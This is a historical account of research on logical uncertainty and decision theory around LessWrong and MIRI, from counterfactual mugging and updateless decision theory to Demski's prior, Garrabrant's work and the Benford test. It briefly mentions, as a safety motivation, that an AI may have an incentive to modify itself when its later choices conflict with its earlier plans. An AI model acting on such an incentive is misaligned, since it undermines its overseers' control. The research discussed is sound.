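Seidenfeld and colleagues, like Savage, were thinking of a person pricing a bet. Starting in 2009, a small group interested in advanced AI came to the same problem because the decision theories they were designing needed an agent that could reason about its own program. They met on the discussion site LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, and at the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013.

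### An agent that reasons about its own output

Vladimir Nesov introduced *counterfactual mugging*, one of the group's standard puzzles, on March 19, 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. In the puzzle, Omega, a being that is very good at predicting what people do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid after heads. A player who has already seen heads can only lose by paying, but before the toss, a player who would pay after heads can expect to come out far ahead on average.

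An agent following either of the two most common decision theories refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads, although it would favor paying if asked beforehand. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains why this mattered for AI safety. An AI whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. A safe AI would also have to analyze its own behavior and that of any successor it might build.

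On August 13, 2009, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which proposed a theory meant to avoid such conflicts. Yudkowsky had his own theory but seemed unlikely to publish it soon, so Dai combined ideas from the forum with some new ones. In Dai's theory, the agent is a program S that knows its own source code. It receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. To choose between outputs Y and Z, it works out what would follow if S returned Y rather than Z on input X. Any program that uses S as a subroutine would then receive Y. The choice also affects programs that never use S but compute the same thing in another way, as a good predictor might.

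Dai treated the whole world as a program with S somewhere inside it. The agent should return the output Y that maximizes

Σ P_Y(E) U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of the world program, U(E) is the utility of a history, and P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y. This became known as *updateless decision theory*.

In Dai's version of the mugging, the player starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, a player who pays ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. A player who refuses has $100 either way. If Omega predicts imperfectly, let q be the probability that it predicts payment when the player pays, and r the probability that it predicts payment when the player refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000q dollars and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000r dollars, so the player should pay if q exceeds r by more than one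 percentage point.

Logical uncertainty enters through the numbers q and r. The code of S and the predictor determines what the predictor will output, so the agent has nothing left to observe, but it has to estimate q and r before S has finished running. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply these estimates, and called how to handle logical uncertainty an open problem. Even the rule of maximizing expected utility was a placeholder until someone solved that problem.

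The subroutine cannot simply condition coherent probabilities on each possible output. If S will refuse, a coherent reasoner gives "S pays" probability 0, so the probability that Omega predicts payment, given that S pays, is 0/0, which is undefined. The agent could evaluate only the option it was going to take. Dai avoided this by giving each possible output its own distribution P_Y, but he did not specify how to calculate it.

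In this theory, the same subroutine also handles ordinary learning, since the agent never explicitly updates by Bayes' theorem. In another of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red and five white balls, and the agent must give the probability that each ball drawn will be red. The agent works out, by deduction or by trying many rules, that it gets the best average score by giving the fraction of remaining balls that are red. This is also the Bayesian answer, but the agent reaches it by reasoning about which program would score well.

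In 2010 Dai corrected a flaw in the theory by having the agent choose a policy, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the value of a policy f as EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E), where M(f,E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it follows f. The theory was still incomplete, because M is the mathematical intuition that nobody knew how to build.

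The group also had a reason to study logical uncertainty that did not depend on updateless decision theory. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, pointed out that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, and argued that highly reliable artificial reasoners would require a better theory of it. This claim is more modest and easier to accept, because any program that plans with limited time has to guess at the results of calculations it hasn't done. The decision theories still made the need more urgent, because they gave no answers at all without such guesses.

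### Demski's random theories

Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, made this circle's first proposal for where logical probabilities could come from. His *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) adapted an idea Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s.

Solomonoff's *universal prior*, M, comes from feeding random bits to a computer that can run any program. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. Random bits produce a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries and a 30-bit program about once in a billion, so sequences with short programs get more probability. For every computable probability distribution Q over sequences, there is a constant α > 0 such that M(x) > αQ(x) for every sequence x. So someone who starts with M needs only a fixed amount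 of extra evidence to reach the conclusions of someone who started with Q.

One could try to apply M to logic by numbering all the sentences and letting the nth bit record whether sentence n is true. Demski gave two reasons why this fails:

1. M takes no account of what the bits mean. After learning that A is true, it may still give some probability to "not A", which is just another bit further along.
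2. The programs behind M print their bits in order. A program can list the consequences of some axioms as it finds their proofs, but in general it cannot list them in numerical order, because it may never find out whether sentence 40 is a consequence and so could never move on to sentence 41.

To deal with the second problem, Demski considered programs that print bits in any order, each with its position. This requires a rule for programs that contradict themselves, for example by printing 1 for position 40 and later printing 0 for it. The rule can keep the earlier bit, discard the whole program, or keep the later bit. Keeping the later bit allows the most expressive programs, but nobody can approximate the resulting prior. None of the three rules makes the bits logically consistent.

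Demski kept Solomonoff's method of building things at random, with simpler ones more likely, but built logical theories instead of bit sequences. A *theory* here is a set of sentences. A simple random grammar produces the sentences by choosing each symbol with some fixed probability. To number a symbol, for example, it chooses each of the ten digits with probability 1/11 and stops with probability 1/11. The number 7 then has probability 1/121, and 77 has probability 1/1,331. The process has three steps:

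1. Draw a random sentence from the grammar.
2. Keep it, unless it contradicts the sentences already kept.
3. Go back to step 1, and continue forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. For arithmetic, the process can start with the Peano axioms already in place.

### Why the probabilities are coherent

Every sentence has some chance g > 0 of coming up on each draw. The chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − g)^n, which approaches 0 as n grows. So a sentence that never conflicts with the kept sentences will eventually enter the theory, with probability 1.

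The three conditions for coherence follow from this. A provable sentence cannot contradict a consistent list, so the process eventually keeps it, and its probability is 1. A disprovable sentence contradicts the axioms, so its probability is 0.

For the remaining condition, take any sentence B. The process can't keep both B and "not B", and it can't rule out both, because a consistent list is always consistent with at least one of them. So it eventually keeps exactly one. If the theory also contains A, either "A and B" or "A and not B" follows from the sentences kept so far. A sentence that follows from a consistent list can't contradict it, so the process eventually keeps that one too. Every theory containing A therefore contains exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B", so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

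To see how the process assigns probabilities, suppose the grammar produces only three sentences. It produces "Max is a raven" with probability 1/2, "if Max is a raven, Max is black" with probability 1/4, and "Max is not black" with probability 1/4. Any two of these are consistent, but all three are not, so the process keeps the first two different sentences it draws and rejects the third.

One possible run begins with "Max is a raven". The other two sentences are now equally likely to come up next. If the process draws "if Max is a raven, Max is black", it keeps that too, and from then on it rejects "Max is not black". This order has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The opposite order of the two kept sentences has probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, so the chance of rejecting "Max is not black" is 5/12. The same calculation for the other sentences gives:

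| Rejected sentence | Probability | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| "Max is not black" | 5/12 | Max is a black raven |
| "If Max is a raven, Max is black" | 5/12 | Max is a raven that is not black |
| "Max is a raven" | 2/12 | Max is neither a raven nor black |

The probability that Max is a raven is 10/12, and the probability that Max is black is 5/12. These numbers are coherent, and unlike with Garber's calculator, nobody had to supply them sentence by sentence.

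These probabilities depend on the grammar. If it produced the three sentences equally often, the probability that Max is a raven would fall from 10/12 to 8/12. The result also depends on how the reasoner learns a fact. If it learns that Max is not black and conditions on this by Bayes' theorem, the last two rows of the table remain and "Max is a raven" has probability 5/7, or about 0.71. If it instead restarts the process with "Max is not black" already in the theory, the probability is 2/3 that "Max is a raven" comes up before the conditional sentence and so enters the theory. Because the two methods give different probabilities, distributions that start from a given theory need a separate notation, which Demski's *The two update problem part 1* provides.

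Solomonoff's inequality limits how much an arbitrary choice of machine can worsen sequence predictions. Demski conjectured a weaker guarantee for the logical prior but did not have a full proof. Under his conjecture, the logical prior might need some fixed multiple of the evidence that a comparable program-based prior would need to predict bit sequences.

### Approximating the prior

Since no program can be sure that a list of sentences is free of contradictions, Demski's approximation puts a time limit on the search for them and keeps raising it. To estimate P(A), the program starts with a time limit t = 1 and two counters, y and n, which also start at 1. It then repeats the following round:

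1. Start an empty list and add random sentences to it.
2. After adding each sentence, search for a contradiction for time t, and remove the sentence if the search finds one.
3. Stop when the list contains A or "not A". Add 1 to y if it contains A, and otherwise add 1 to n.
4. Increase t by 1 and begin the next round.

The estimate at any time is y/(y + n). Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so the program becomes less likely to miss one as t grows. The early rounds contain mistakes, but their share of the total shrinks. In the toy case, "Max is not black" should have probability 7/12, or about 0.583. Suppose the program misses the contradiction throughout the first 100 rounds and counts all of them in favor of that sentence. If the next 9,900 rounds have the right frequency, the estimate after 10,000 rounds will be about 0.588.

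Demski thought that the approximation had some good properties, though he did not claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience. If the program has too little time to find a proof of a sentence, it treats the sentence like one that has no proof and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits the evidence, using any connections it can find. The probability of "for every n, F(n)" should then tend to rise as the program confirms more instances, even if a long proof exists. Demski added that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation. In later tests, the intermediate estimates failed on simple frequencies.

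Demski also noted that confidence in a general statement need not approach 1, however many instances the reasoner sees. Suppose that the process draws, early on, a sentence with three parts: F holds for 0, F holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, and F fails for some number. Without an axiom of induction that applies to F, this sentence is consistent, because F might fail only for a nonstandard number. The sentence implies F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, so seeing these instances never lowers the positive probability it started with.

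### A prior that confirms general laws

Hutter and colleagues wanted exactly the guarantee that Demski's prior lacks. They presented their work in New York in 2011 and posted the paper in September 2012. They started from a practical question: if some sentences have known probabilities, what probabilities should all the other sentences have? They listed six requirements for an answer:

1. The probabilities agree with what the reasoner already knows.
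2. They allow a consistent procedure for inference.
3. When all the given probabilities are 0 or 1, the procedure reduces to ordinary deduction.
4. The reasoner can learn from evidence by Bayes' theorem.
5. It learns the truth in the limit.
6. In particular, it can confirm statements about all cases.

To meet the last requirement, the prior must satisfy the Gaifman condition and must not give probability 0 to general statements that could be true. Hutter and colleagues named the second property after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. The Gaifman condition forces some consistent sentences to have probability 0, so they required Cournot's property only for sentences with a *separating model*, which is roughly a model where any two properties that differ do so on some object the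 language can name. This excludes models in which a general statement fails only for a nonstandard number.

They proved that such a prior exists for any language with a countable vocabulary. They listed all the sentences that have a separating model. For the ith sentence, they chose one separating model in which it is true and gave that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Each listed sentence has positive probability because it is true in at least the model chosen for it. The Gaifman condition holds because a general statement is true in a separating model whenever all its nameable instances are.

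Hutter and colleagues used an example about ravens to argue that a prior must take account of sentences about "all" from the start, even if the reasoner only wants to predict the next raven. Suppose a prior treats the colors of different ravens as independent and gives each raven a probability of 1/2 of being black. After a thousand black ravens, the next one still has a probability of 1/2 of being black. The probability that the next m ravens are all black is (1/2)^m, which approaches 0 as m grows, so the prior gives "all ravens are black" probability 0. The reasoner is therefore certain that a raven of another color exists, and remains certain however many black ravens it sees.

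If the reasoner is certain of what it knows, it conditions the prior on that knowledge. If the knowledge is uncertain, such as a 70% probability for some sentence, the reasoner changes the prior as little as possible to fit it. The size of the change is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The theory achieves these guarantees with a prior that cannot be calculated, because no general procedure determines whether a sentence has a separating model or which other sentences are true in that model. Hutter and colleagues described how an agent might use their theory, but they called the agent fictitious for this reason and left open how to approximate it.

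Mercier and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition follows from the assumption that the sentences are about a fixed domain, such as the ordinary natural numbers. In pure arithmetic, as in Gaifman and Snir's models, a reasoner that satisfies the condition and gets every finite calculation right must give every truth probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0, and no program can reach those probabilities even in the limit. Demski's prior can be approximated by a program, but unlike a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition, it cannot fully confirm general statements.

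### Two results from MIRI's workshops

MIRI began holding research workshops on logic and probability, and an early one started a parallel project on self-reference. In 1936 Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way around this by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They proved that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a coherent reasoner assigns to the language's sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. Their principle is that if P(A) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain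 of this and hence of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. So P(G) must be exactly 1/2. This causes no contradiction because the reasoner knows its own probabilities only to within some margin. The result mattered to MIRI because a self-modifying AI would need to reason about its own beliefs. But the reasoner was still logically omniscient, and *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post about the result, cautioned that the work needed a computable version and a demonstration with a self-modifying agent.

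At the July 2013 workshop, Will Sawin of Princeton and Demski asked whether an approximable prior could satisfy at least the simplest part of the Gaifman condition. Their result concerns two kinds of sentence. A *Π1 sentence* states that every number passes a particular test, which a program can carry out in finite time. Goldbach's conjecture is an example, since a program can check any given even number. A *Π2 sentence* states that for every number m there is a number n such that m and n together pass such a test. The twin prime conjecture is an example, because it states that for every m there is a pair of twin primes larger than m.

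MIRI's *New report* (2014), which released Sawin and Demski's paper more than a year after the workshop, describes a drawback of requiring confidence in true Π1 sentences to approach 1. Suppose that a program can approximate P in the limit, that P is coherent, and that P gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. Then for any positive number, however small, P gives some short, true Π2 sentence a lower probability.

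The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel showed how to construct in arithmetic. Let P_n(A) be the program's nth estimate of the probability of A, and let G be the sentence "for every m there is an n greater than m such that P_n(G) is below 0.01". G is a Π2 sentence, and it means that infinitely many of the program's estimates for G are below 0.01.

1. Suppose that G is false. Then there is some m after which the estimate never falls below 0.01.
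2. "After step m, the estimate for G is never below 0.01" is then a true Π1 sentence, so P gives it probability 1.
3. That sentence implies "not G", so P(not G) is 1 and P(G) is 0.
4. But if P(G) is 0, the estimates must approach 0, which is impossible if they never fall below 0.01 after step m. So G is true.
5. Since G is true, the estimates fall below 0.01 infinitely often. They also converge, so their limit P(G) is at most 0.01.

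The same argument works with one in a million instead of 0.01. G is short because it needs little more than the program's own code.

G is one of infinitely many exceptions. By steps like 2 and 3, P gives probability 0 to every false Π2 sentence. If it gave probability of at least 0.01 to all but finitely many of the true ones, a program could tell true from false in the limit by checking which estimates stayed away from 0 and keeping a list of the exceptions. Computability theory rules out such a program. Handling a few odd sentences separately therefore cannot fix the problem, though this does not show that the twin prime conjecture or any other familiar statement is among the exceptions.

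Coherent probabilities that a program can approximate must therefore either violate the Gaifman condition, even for Π1 sentences, or assign probabilities near 0 to some true Π2 sentences. Demski's prior already violated the Gaifman condition. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the Peano axioms cannot prove it, his process has some chance of drawing the conjecture's negation first and keeping it, so the conjecture's probability stays below 1 no matter how many even numbers the reasoner checks.

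## First attempts at reasoning with finite time, 2013 and 2014

By late 2013, researchers around MIRI had Demski's prior and the one by Hutter and colleagues, but no account of what a reasoner with limited time should believe. Several people tried to develop one over the next year.

MIRI held a workshop on logic and probability from December 14 to 20, 2013, and the participants wrote up their results in short notes within days. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes work on priors for mathematical statements that Hahn did there with Paul Christiano and others.

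### A mathematician with finite memory

Hahn imagined a mathematician who can keep only a limited set S of sentences in mind. S contains the negation of every sentence in it. Much as in Gaifman's local algebras, the mathematician's probabilities must obey the usual axioms of probability within S, but they have to respect a proof only if every sentence it uses is in S. When the mathematician accepts a new axiom, they update by Bayes' theorem.

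These conditions, like Gaifman's, allow a great many priors. To narrow the choice, the participants settled on four more properties that a good prior should have:

1. A program can compute it, and can quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
2. As S grows, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences join S.
3. A sentence of length ℓ has a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, unless coherence forces it to be 0. A 20-bit sentence therefore never starts below about one in a million.
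4. Someone who learns that 90% of a sequence of statements are true gives any particular one of them a probability of about 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise.

Demski's random process adapts easily to a finite S, with the chance of drawing a sentence proportional to 2^−ℓ. Hahn found that the resulting prior has the second and third properties, but thought it would be hard to compute quickly. Most of the discussion was about the fourth property. Christiano was the first to suspect that Demski's prior lacked it.

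### How 90% becomes 50%

Demski's process can assign the wrong probabilities even in a small case. If a reasoner knows only that exactly nine of ten unrelated statements, F(1) to F(10), are true, it should give each a probability of 0.9. If Demski's process starts with this knowledge as an axiom and is as likely to draw a statement as its negation, the first statement it settles is false half the time, and all the others must then be true. If the first is true, the second has an even chance of being false, and so on. The first statement settled is therefore true with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.75 and the third with probability 0.875.

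This would be harmless if the process drew the statements in random order, because the average over all ten positions is 0.9, but it tends to draw short ones first.

Hahn's own example has 10^100 statements, of which exactly 90% are true. The process in effect flips fair coins for about the first 2 × 10^99 of them. Half of these come out false, which uses up all 10^99 of the permitted exceptions, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 statements must be true. F(1) is short and comes up early, so its probability is about 0.5. The same is true of F(c) for any large number c that has a short formula. Hahn's choice of c was

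c = ⌊7^(7^(7^7)) × π⌋ mod 10^100,

which means multiplying a tower of four sevens by pi, rounding down and keeping the last hundred digits. Most hundred-digit numbers have no description much shorter than their digits, so F(c) comes up long before most of the other statements. The reasoner ends up expecting exceptions to a statistical rule mainly among statements with short descriptions, though nothing connects their length with their truth.

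The 10^100th digit of pi also has a short description. By the same mechanism, a reasoner who knew that one digit in ten is a 7, but had no time to calculate this one, could assign a probability of about 0.5 to its being a 7.

One objection to the calculation is that it puts the 90% figure in place before the process starts, whereas the fourth property is about conditioning on the figure afterwards. If the process draws only F(1) to F(10) and their negations, all 1,024 combinations of truth values are equally likely. In ten of these combinations, exactly nine of the statements F(1) to F(10) are true. Each statement is true in nine of those ten combinations, so conditioning on the figure gives each statement a probability of exactly 0.9.

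But the process can also draw the sentence "exactly nine are true". Suppose it settles this sentence first in half of its runs and last in the other half. It then accepts the sentence at the start in 25% of runs, while coin flips alone produce nine truths in only about 0.5% of runs. So in about 98% of the runs where the sentence is true, the process accepted it first and the bias is present. With 10^100 statements, coin flips would practically never produce 90% truths, so the objection becomes very weak.

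A better defense of Demski's prior is that the process can also draw general laws. "F(n) is true unless n is a multiple of 10" is short and fits the 90% figure exactly, so learning the figure makes this law more probable. In a run that includes the law, the process flips no coins for F(c). The total effect of such laws is hard to calculate, and Hahn wrote only that Demski's scheme "does not seem to satisfy" the fourth property.

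The workshop produced several unfinished ideas for a repair. Hahn thought the most promising was to change what the reasoner learns, from "90% of the statements are true" to "a statement drawn at random, with short ones more likely, is true with probability 90%". If short statements supplied most of the exceptions, the 90% figure would then be wrong. But the reasoner's language has no term for the probability of drawing each statement, so someone would have to add one and extend the definition of coherence to cover it.

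Another idea was to use data compression. A long random sequence of statements that are true 90% of the time carries only about 0.47 bits per statement, so a shorter sequence of sentences could encode it. If the process flipped fair coins for the shorter sequence and then decoded the result, about 90% of the original statements would come out true. Christiano suggested abandoning the random process and choosing the coherent probabilities that maximize a quantity similar to entropy, such as

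−Σ μ(A) P(A) log P(A),

where the sum runs over the sentences in S and μ(A) = 2^−ℓ gives short sentences more weight.

### Christiano's weaker consistency

In June 2014 MIRI released "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics" by Christiano, then a student at the University of California, Berkeley. Christiano wanted a practical algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. The main technical difficulty was to relax the requirement of logical consistency enough that a reasoner with limited time could meet it, without losing useful inferences or correct updates.

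*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, a discussion from soon afterwards, has a simplified version of the method:

1. Choose a limited set of sentences, along with their negations.
2. Require only the kinds of consistency that a program can check between pairs of sentences in polynomial time. For example, "A" and "not not A" must have the same probability.
3. Give each sentence a starting weight, called a *pre-prior*, which is larger for shorter sentences.
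4. Among all the probabilities that pass the checks, choose those closest to the starting weights. Cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, defines "closest".

The probabilities of a sentence and its negation must also add up to 1. A reasoner who knows nothing else gives each 1/2, so a long sentence doesn't get a tiny probability just for being long. The weights matter when there are more than two competing answers.

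A distant digit of pi has ten possible values, each stated by its own sentence. If the conditions establish that exactly one of these sentences is true and all ten are equally long, symmetry gives each a probability of 0.1. A method like Christiano's selects this answer, which the theories of Good, Hacking and Gaifman had only allowed.

In such a scheme, a reasoner who learns a sentence E can change its beliefs by conditioning on E with Bayes' theorem. If it notices a logical relation instead, such as that A contradicts E, it has a new condition to satisfy and must repeat the fourth step. Until it repeats that step, A can keep a positive probability even after the reasoner has learned E.

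Garrabrant and colleagues later objected that Christiano's report and Demski's work, like Hacking's, give no guidance about an implication that the reasoner suspects but has not proved.

Christiano also used the framework to ask how physical observations can be evidence about mathematics. He treats a mathematical theory as *latent structure*, something unobserved that explains regularities in observations. For instance, if computers in different places all search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and none finds one, the truth of Goldbach's conjecture would explain all these results. The failed searches can then raise the conjecture's probability, just as observations raise the probability of a law of physics.

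### From the top down or from the bottom up

A top-down method starts with an ideal probability distribution, defined by the properties it should have, and relaxes it to suit a reasoner with limited time. The prior of Hutter and colleagues is the clearest example. A short, elegant definition makes it easier to prove theorems about the distribution, and the designer can include a preference for short sentences without deriving it from anything. A bottom-up method starts with an agent who has proved a few facts and determines what that agent should believe. The method has to be computable from the outset, and each of its rules should be a sensible principle of reasoning.

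The bottom-up method in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* chooses some sentences, rules out the combinations of truth values it can prove impossible, and spreads probability as evenly as possible over the rest. With two sentences, A and B, and no proofs, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, so P(A) and P(B) are both 1/2. A proof that A implies B rules out "A and not B". The other three combinations then have probability 1/3 each, so P(A) is 1/3 and P(B) is 2/3.

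This approach is easy to defend step by step, but it cannot learn from examples. An agent that has proved F(1) through F(1000) but nothing about F(1001) still gives F(1001) a probability of 1/2, as in the raven example from Hutter and colleagues. A pre-prior helps because the sentence "F(n) for every n" is short and starts with substantial weight, which it can keep as competing sentences are disproved.

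*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* accepts that a pre-prior is essential for guarantees about inductive learning, but asks what information a reasoner has for believing that longer sentences are less likely to be true. The worry is reasonable, because a reasoner who writes numbers in binary would favor 1 over 7 as the digit of pi only because 1 takes one symbol to write and 7 takes three, which has nothing to do with pi.

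When time is limited, the two kinds of method look much alike, since both check a limited set of sentences for simple inconsistencies and adjust the probabilities accordingly. Demski's process does roughly the same if it makes only quick checks. Given three sentences of which exactly one must be true, it accepts the first one it draws, so the probabilities of drawing each sentence act as a pre-prior. The comparison is only weak evidence that good methods converge in general, because the similarity to Christiano's report prompted the comparison in the first place.

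### Garrabrant's first proposal

Scott Garrabrant, later first author on *Logical Induction*, came to the subject in 2013 from the question of how to combine several probabilities for the same event. An agent might assign different probabilities to two statements and then find that the statements are logically equivalent. Garrabrant generalized this into a procedure. Whenever exactly one of several sentences must be true but their probabilities don't add up to 1, the agent shifts the probabilities until they do.

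In December 2013 Garrabrant described the idea to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from the LessWrong meetup in Los Angeles. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and said that the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his own. In April 2014 the two started a local workshop to study it, the first in a series of groups that MIRI called MIRIx.

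Garrabrant wrote up the mathematics in June 2014 and later reposted it as *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*. Each sentence A has a weight μ(A), and the weights add up to 1. A contributes μ(A) log₂ P(A) to the agent's score if it is true and μ(A) log₂(1 − P(A)) if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and giving every sentence a probability of 1/2 scores −1. To correct an inconsistency, the agent multiplies the odds on each sentence involved by 2^(x/μ(A)) or 2^(−x/μ(A)), choosing x to make the probabilities consistent.

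Suppose exactly one of three equally weighted sentences is true, and the agent assigns each a probability of 1/2. The probabilities add to 1.5, so the agent halves the odds on each sentence from 1:1 to 1:2, which makes each probability 1/3. If no other sentences have weight, the score rises from −1 to about −0.92, whichever of the three is true.

Garrabrant proved that exactly one assignment of probabilities has the best score against an adversary who can choose any truth values the axioms allow, and that this assignment is coherent. The proof also gives a measure of incoherence, which is how much the agent could improve its score in every possible case at once. In the example, this is about 0.08. It was only a conjecture that an agent who starts with every probability at 1/2 and keeps making corrections will reach the best assignment.

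For a finite set of sentences in which each has the same weight as its negation, Christiano's entropy formula selects the same assignment as Garrabrant's method, because the most uncertain coherent beliefs are the safest against an adversary. Garrabrant's best assignment differs from Demski's prior. For example, if exactly one of A, B and C is true, and A has twice the weight of each of the others, Demski's process gives A a probability of 0.375, while Garrabrant's assignment gives it about 0.397.

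Garrabrant and Demski gave up on the proposal when they realized that learning "A implies B" could drastically lower the agent's probability for B. Conditioning on "if A then B" can never do this. The sentence is true whenever B is, so

P(B | if A then B) = P(B)/P(if A then B) ≥ P(B).

An invented example shows how the correction can go wrong. A program will output 1, 2, 3 or 4. The sentences "the output is 1 or 2", "the output is 1 or 3" and "the output is 4" share nearly all the weight equally. Each has probability 1/2, so coherence requires outputs 1 and 4 to have probabilities of about 1/2 and outputs 2 and 3 to have probabilities near 0.

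Suppose the agent is almost certain of A, "the output is 1 or 4", and let B be "the output is 4". The agent now learns that A implies B, which rules out 1 and should leave it almost certain of 4. But once 1 is ruled out, exactly one of the three weighted sentences is true, and their probabilities add up to 1.5. The correction reduces each to 1/3, so the probability of B falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This improves the agent's worst-case score but does not account for the agent having already almost ruled out 2 and 3.

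Demski's prior had a related problem, because restarting the random process with a new axiom differs from conditioning on that axiom. *The two update problem part 2* connects this with a problem about proofs, where improving an approximation after seeing a proof of a sentence also differs from conditioning on the sentence.

Christiano used a paradox to show why this might matter. Suppose a powerful reasoner can prove F(n) at once for every small n, while a weaker one has to watch a computer check each case. The weaker reasoner conditions on each result and quickly becomes more confident that F(n) is true for every n. The powerful one is already certain of the small cases and has to wait for large, slow ones, so being better at proofs might leave it less confident. One possible solution is for the approximation to raise the probability of the general statement as much when it computes a case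 as conditioning would, but *The two update problem part 1* warns that this may be harder than it sounds.

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to discuss logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. The visitors presented the proposal, although they had already abandoned it. The group also discussed assigning a probability of 1/10 to a sufficiently distant digit of pi being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed the Benford test, which formalizes a requirement of this kind.

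### What Soares and Fallenstein thought was missing

MIRI's research agenda at the end of 2014, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), treated logical uncertainty as an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of someone who knows exactly how a complicated machine works but not where a ball dropped into it will come out. They expected almost all reasoning by a smarter-than-human agent to involve this kind of uncertainty, including any reasoning about an environment that contains the agent.

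They divided the problem of assigning probabilities to sentences into two parts. One was to define an "impossible possibility", such as a known machine behaving in a way that it does not. They suggested that, for a reasoner with limited time, this could be any assignment of truth values in which the reasoner has not yet found a contradiction. They left open how such a reasoner could approximate a distribution over complete, consistent theories.

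The other part was to find a good prior over these possibilities. A limited reasoner could start with a rough approximation of the prior and keep refining it, and they thought this process captured the whole problem "in miniature". Neither Demski's prior nor Christiano's seemed fully satisfactory to them.

In January 2015 MIRI released its longer report on the subject, "Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty", which stated that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed. According to the agenda, this was partly because it was not yet clear which properties a logical prior should have, or which of them were possible.

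## Two partial solutions, 2014 to early 2016

After the August 2014 visit to MIRI, Garrabrant and several collaborators turned two vague requirements for a logical prior into exact tests. The first was that a reasoner should assign a probability of about 1/10 to a distant digit of pi being a 7. The second was that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone has proved or disproved either claim. By early 2016 the group had algorithms that met each requirement separately, but none that met both.

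### The Benford test

In the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), Garrabrant first pointed out that convergence in the limit is too weak a test for any single sentence that the axioms prove or disprove, because a program that searches through all possible proofs will pass it. Garrabrant therefore proposed asking the program harder questions as it gets more time. The program has to give a probability to the nth sentence of a sequence within a time limit that depends on n, and it passes if these probabilities approach the right value as n grows.

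The *Benford test* is named after Benford's law, under which the first digit of the numbers in many collections is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 obey this law. Of the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with 1.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* applies Benford's law to the extremely fast-growing sequence of powers of 3 written 3↑ⁿ3. The sequence begins with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and nobody is likely ever to find its first digit. Someone who has to guess the digit quickly knows little more than that the number is a power of 3. An algorithm passes the test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2, about 0.30103, as n grows.

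A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the code, so the paper also has a general version, which covers every sequence of sentences that looks random to fast programs. A sequence can have the right overall frequency and still not look random. The test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* used different numbers, A(n) = n↑ⁿn. When n is a power of 10, so is A(n), so its first digit is 1. Powers of 10 are so rare that they barely affect the overall frequency, but a reasoner who gave these cases a probability of 0.301 would miss an obvious pattern.

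The paper calls a sequence an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if it meets three conditions:

1. The axioms prove or refute every sentence in it. The axioms here are those of ZFC, the standard theory of sets.
2. A program can recognize whether sentence number N belongs to the sequence within a time limit T(N).
3. No fast program can pick out a subsequence with a noticeably different frequency. If a program k bits long picks sentences from the sequence, the share of true ones among the first m differs from p by less than c × k × √(log log m)/√m. The constant c is the same for every program and every m.

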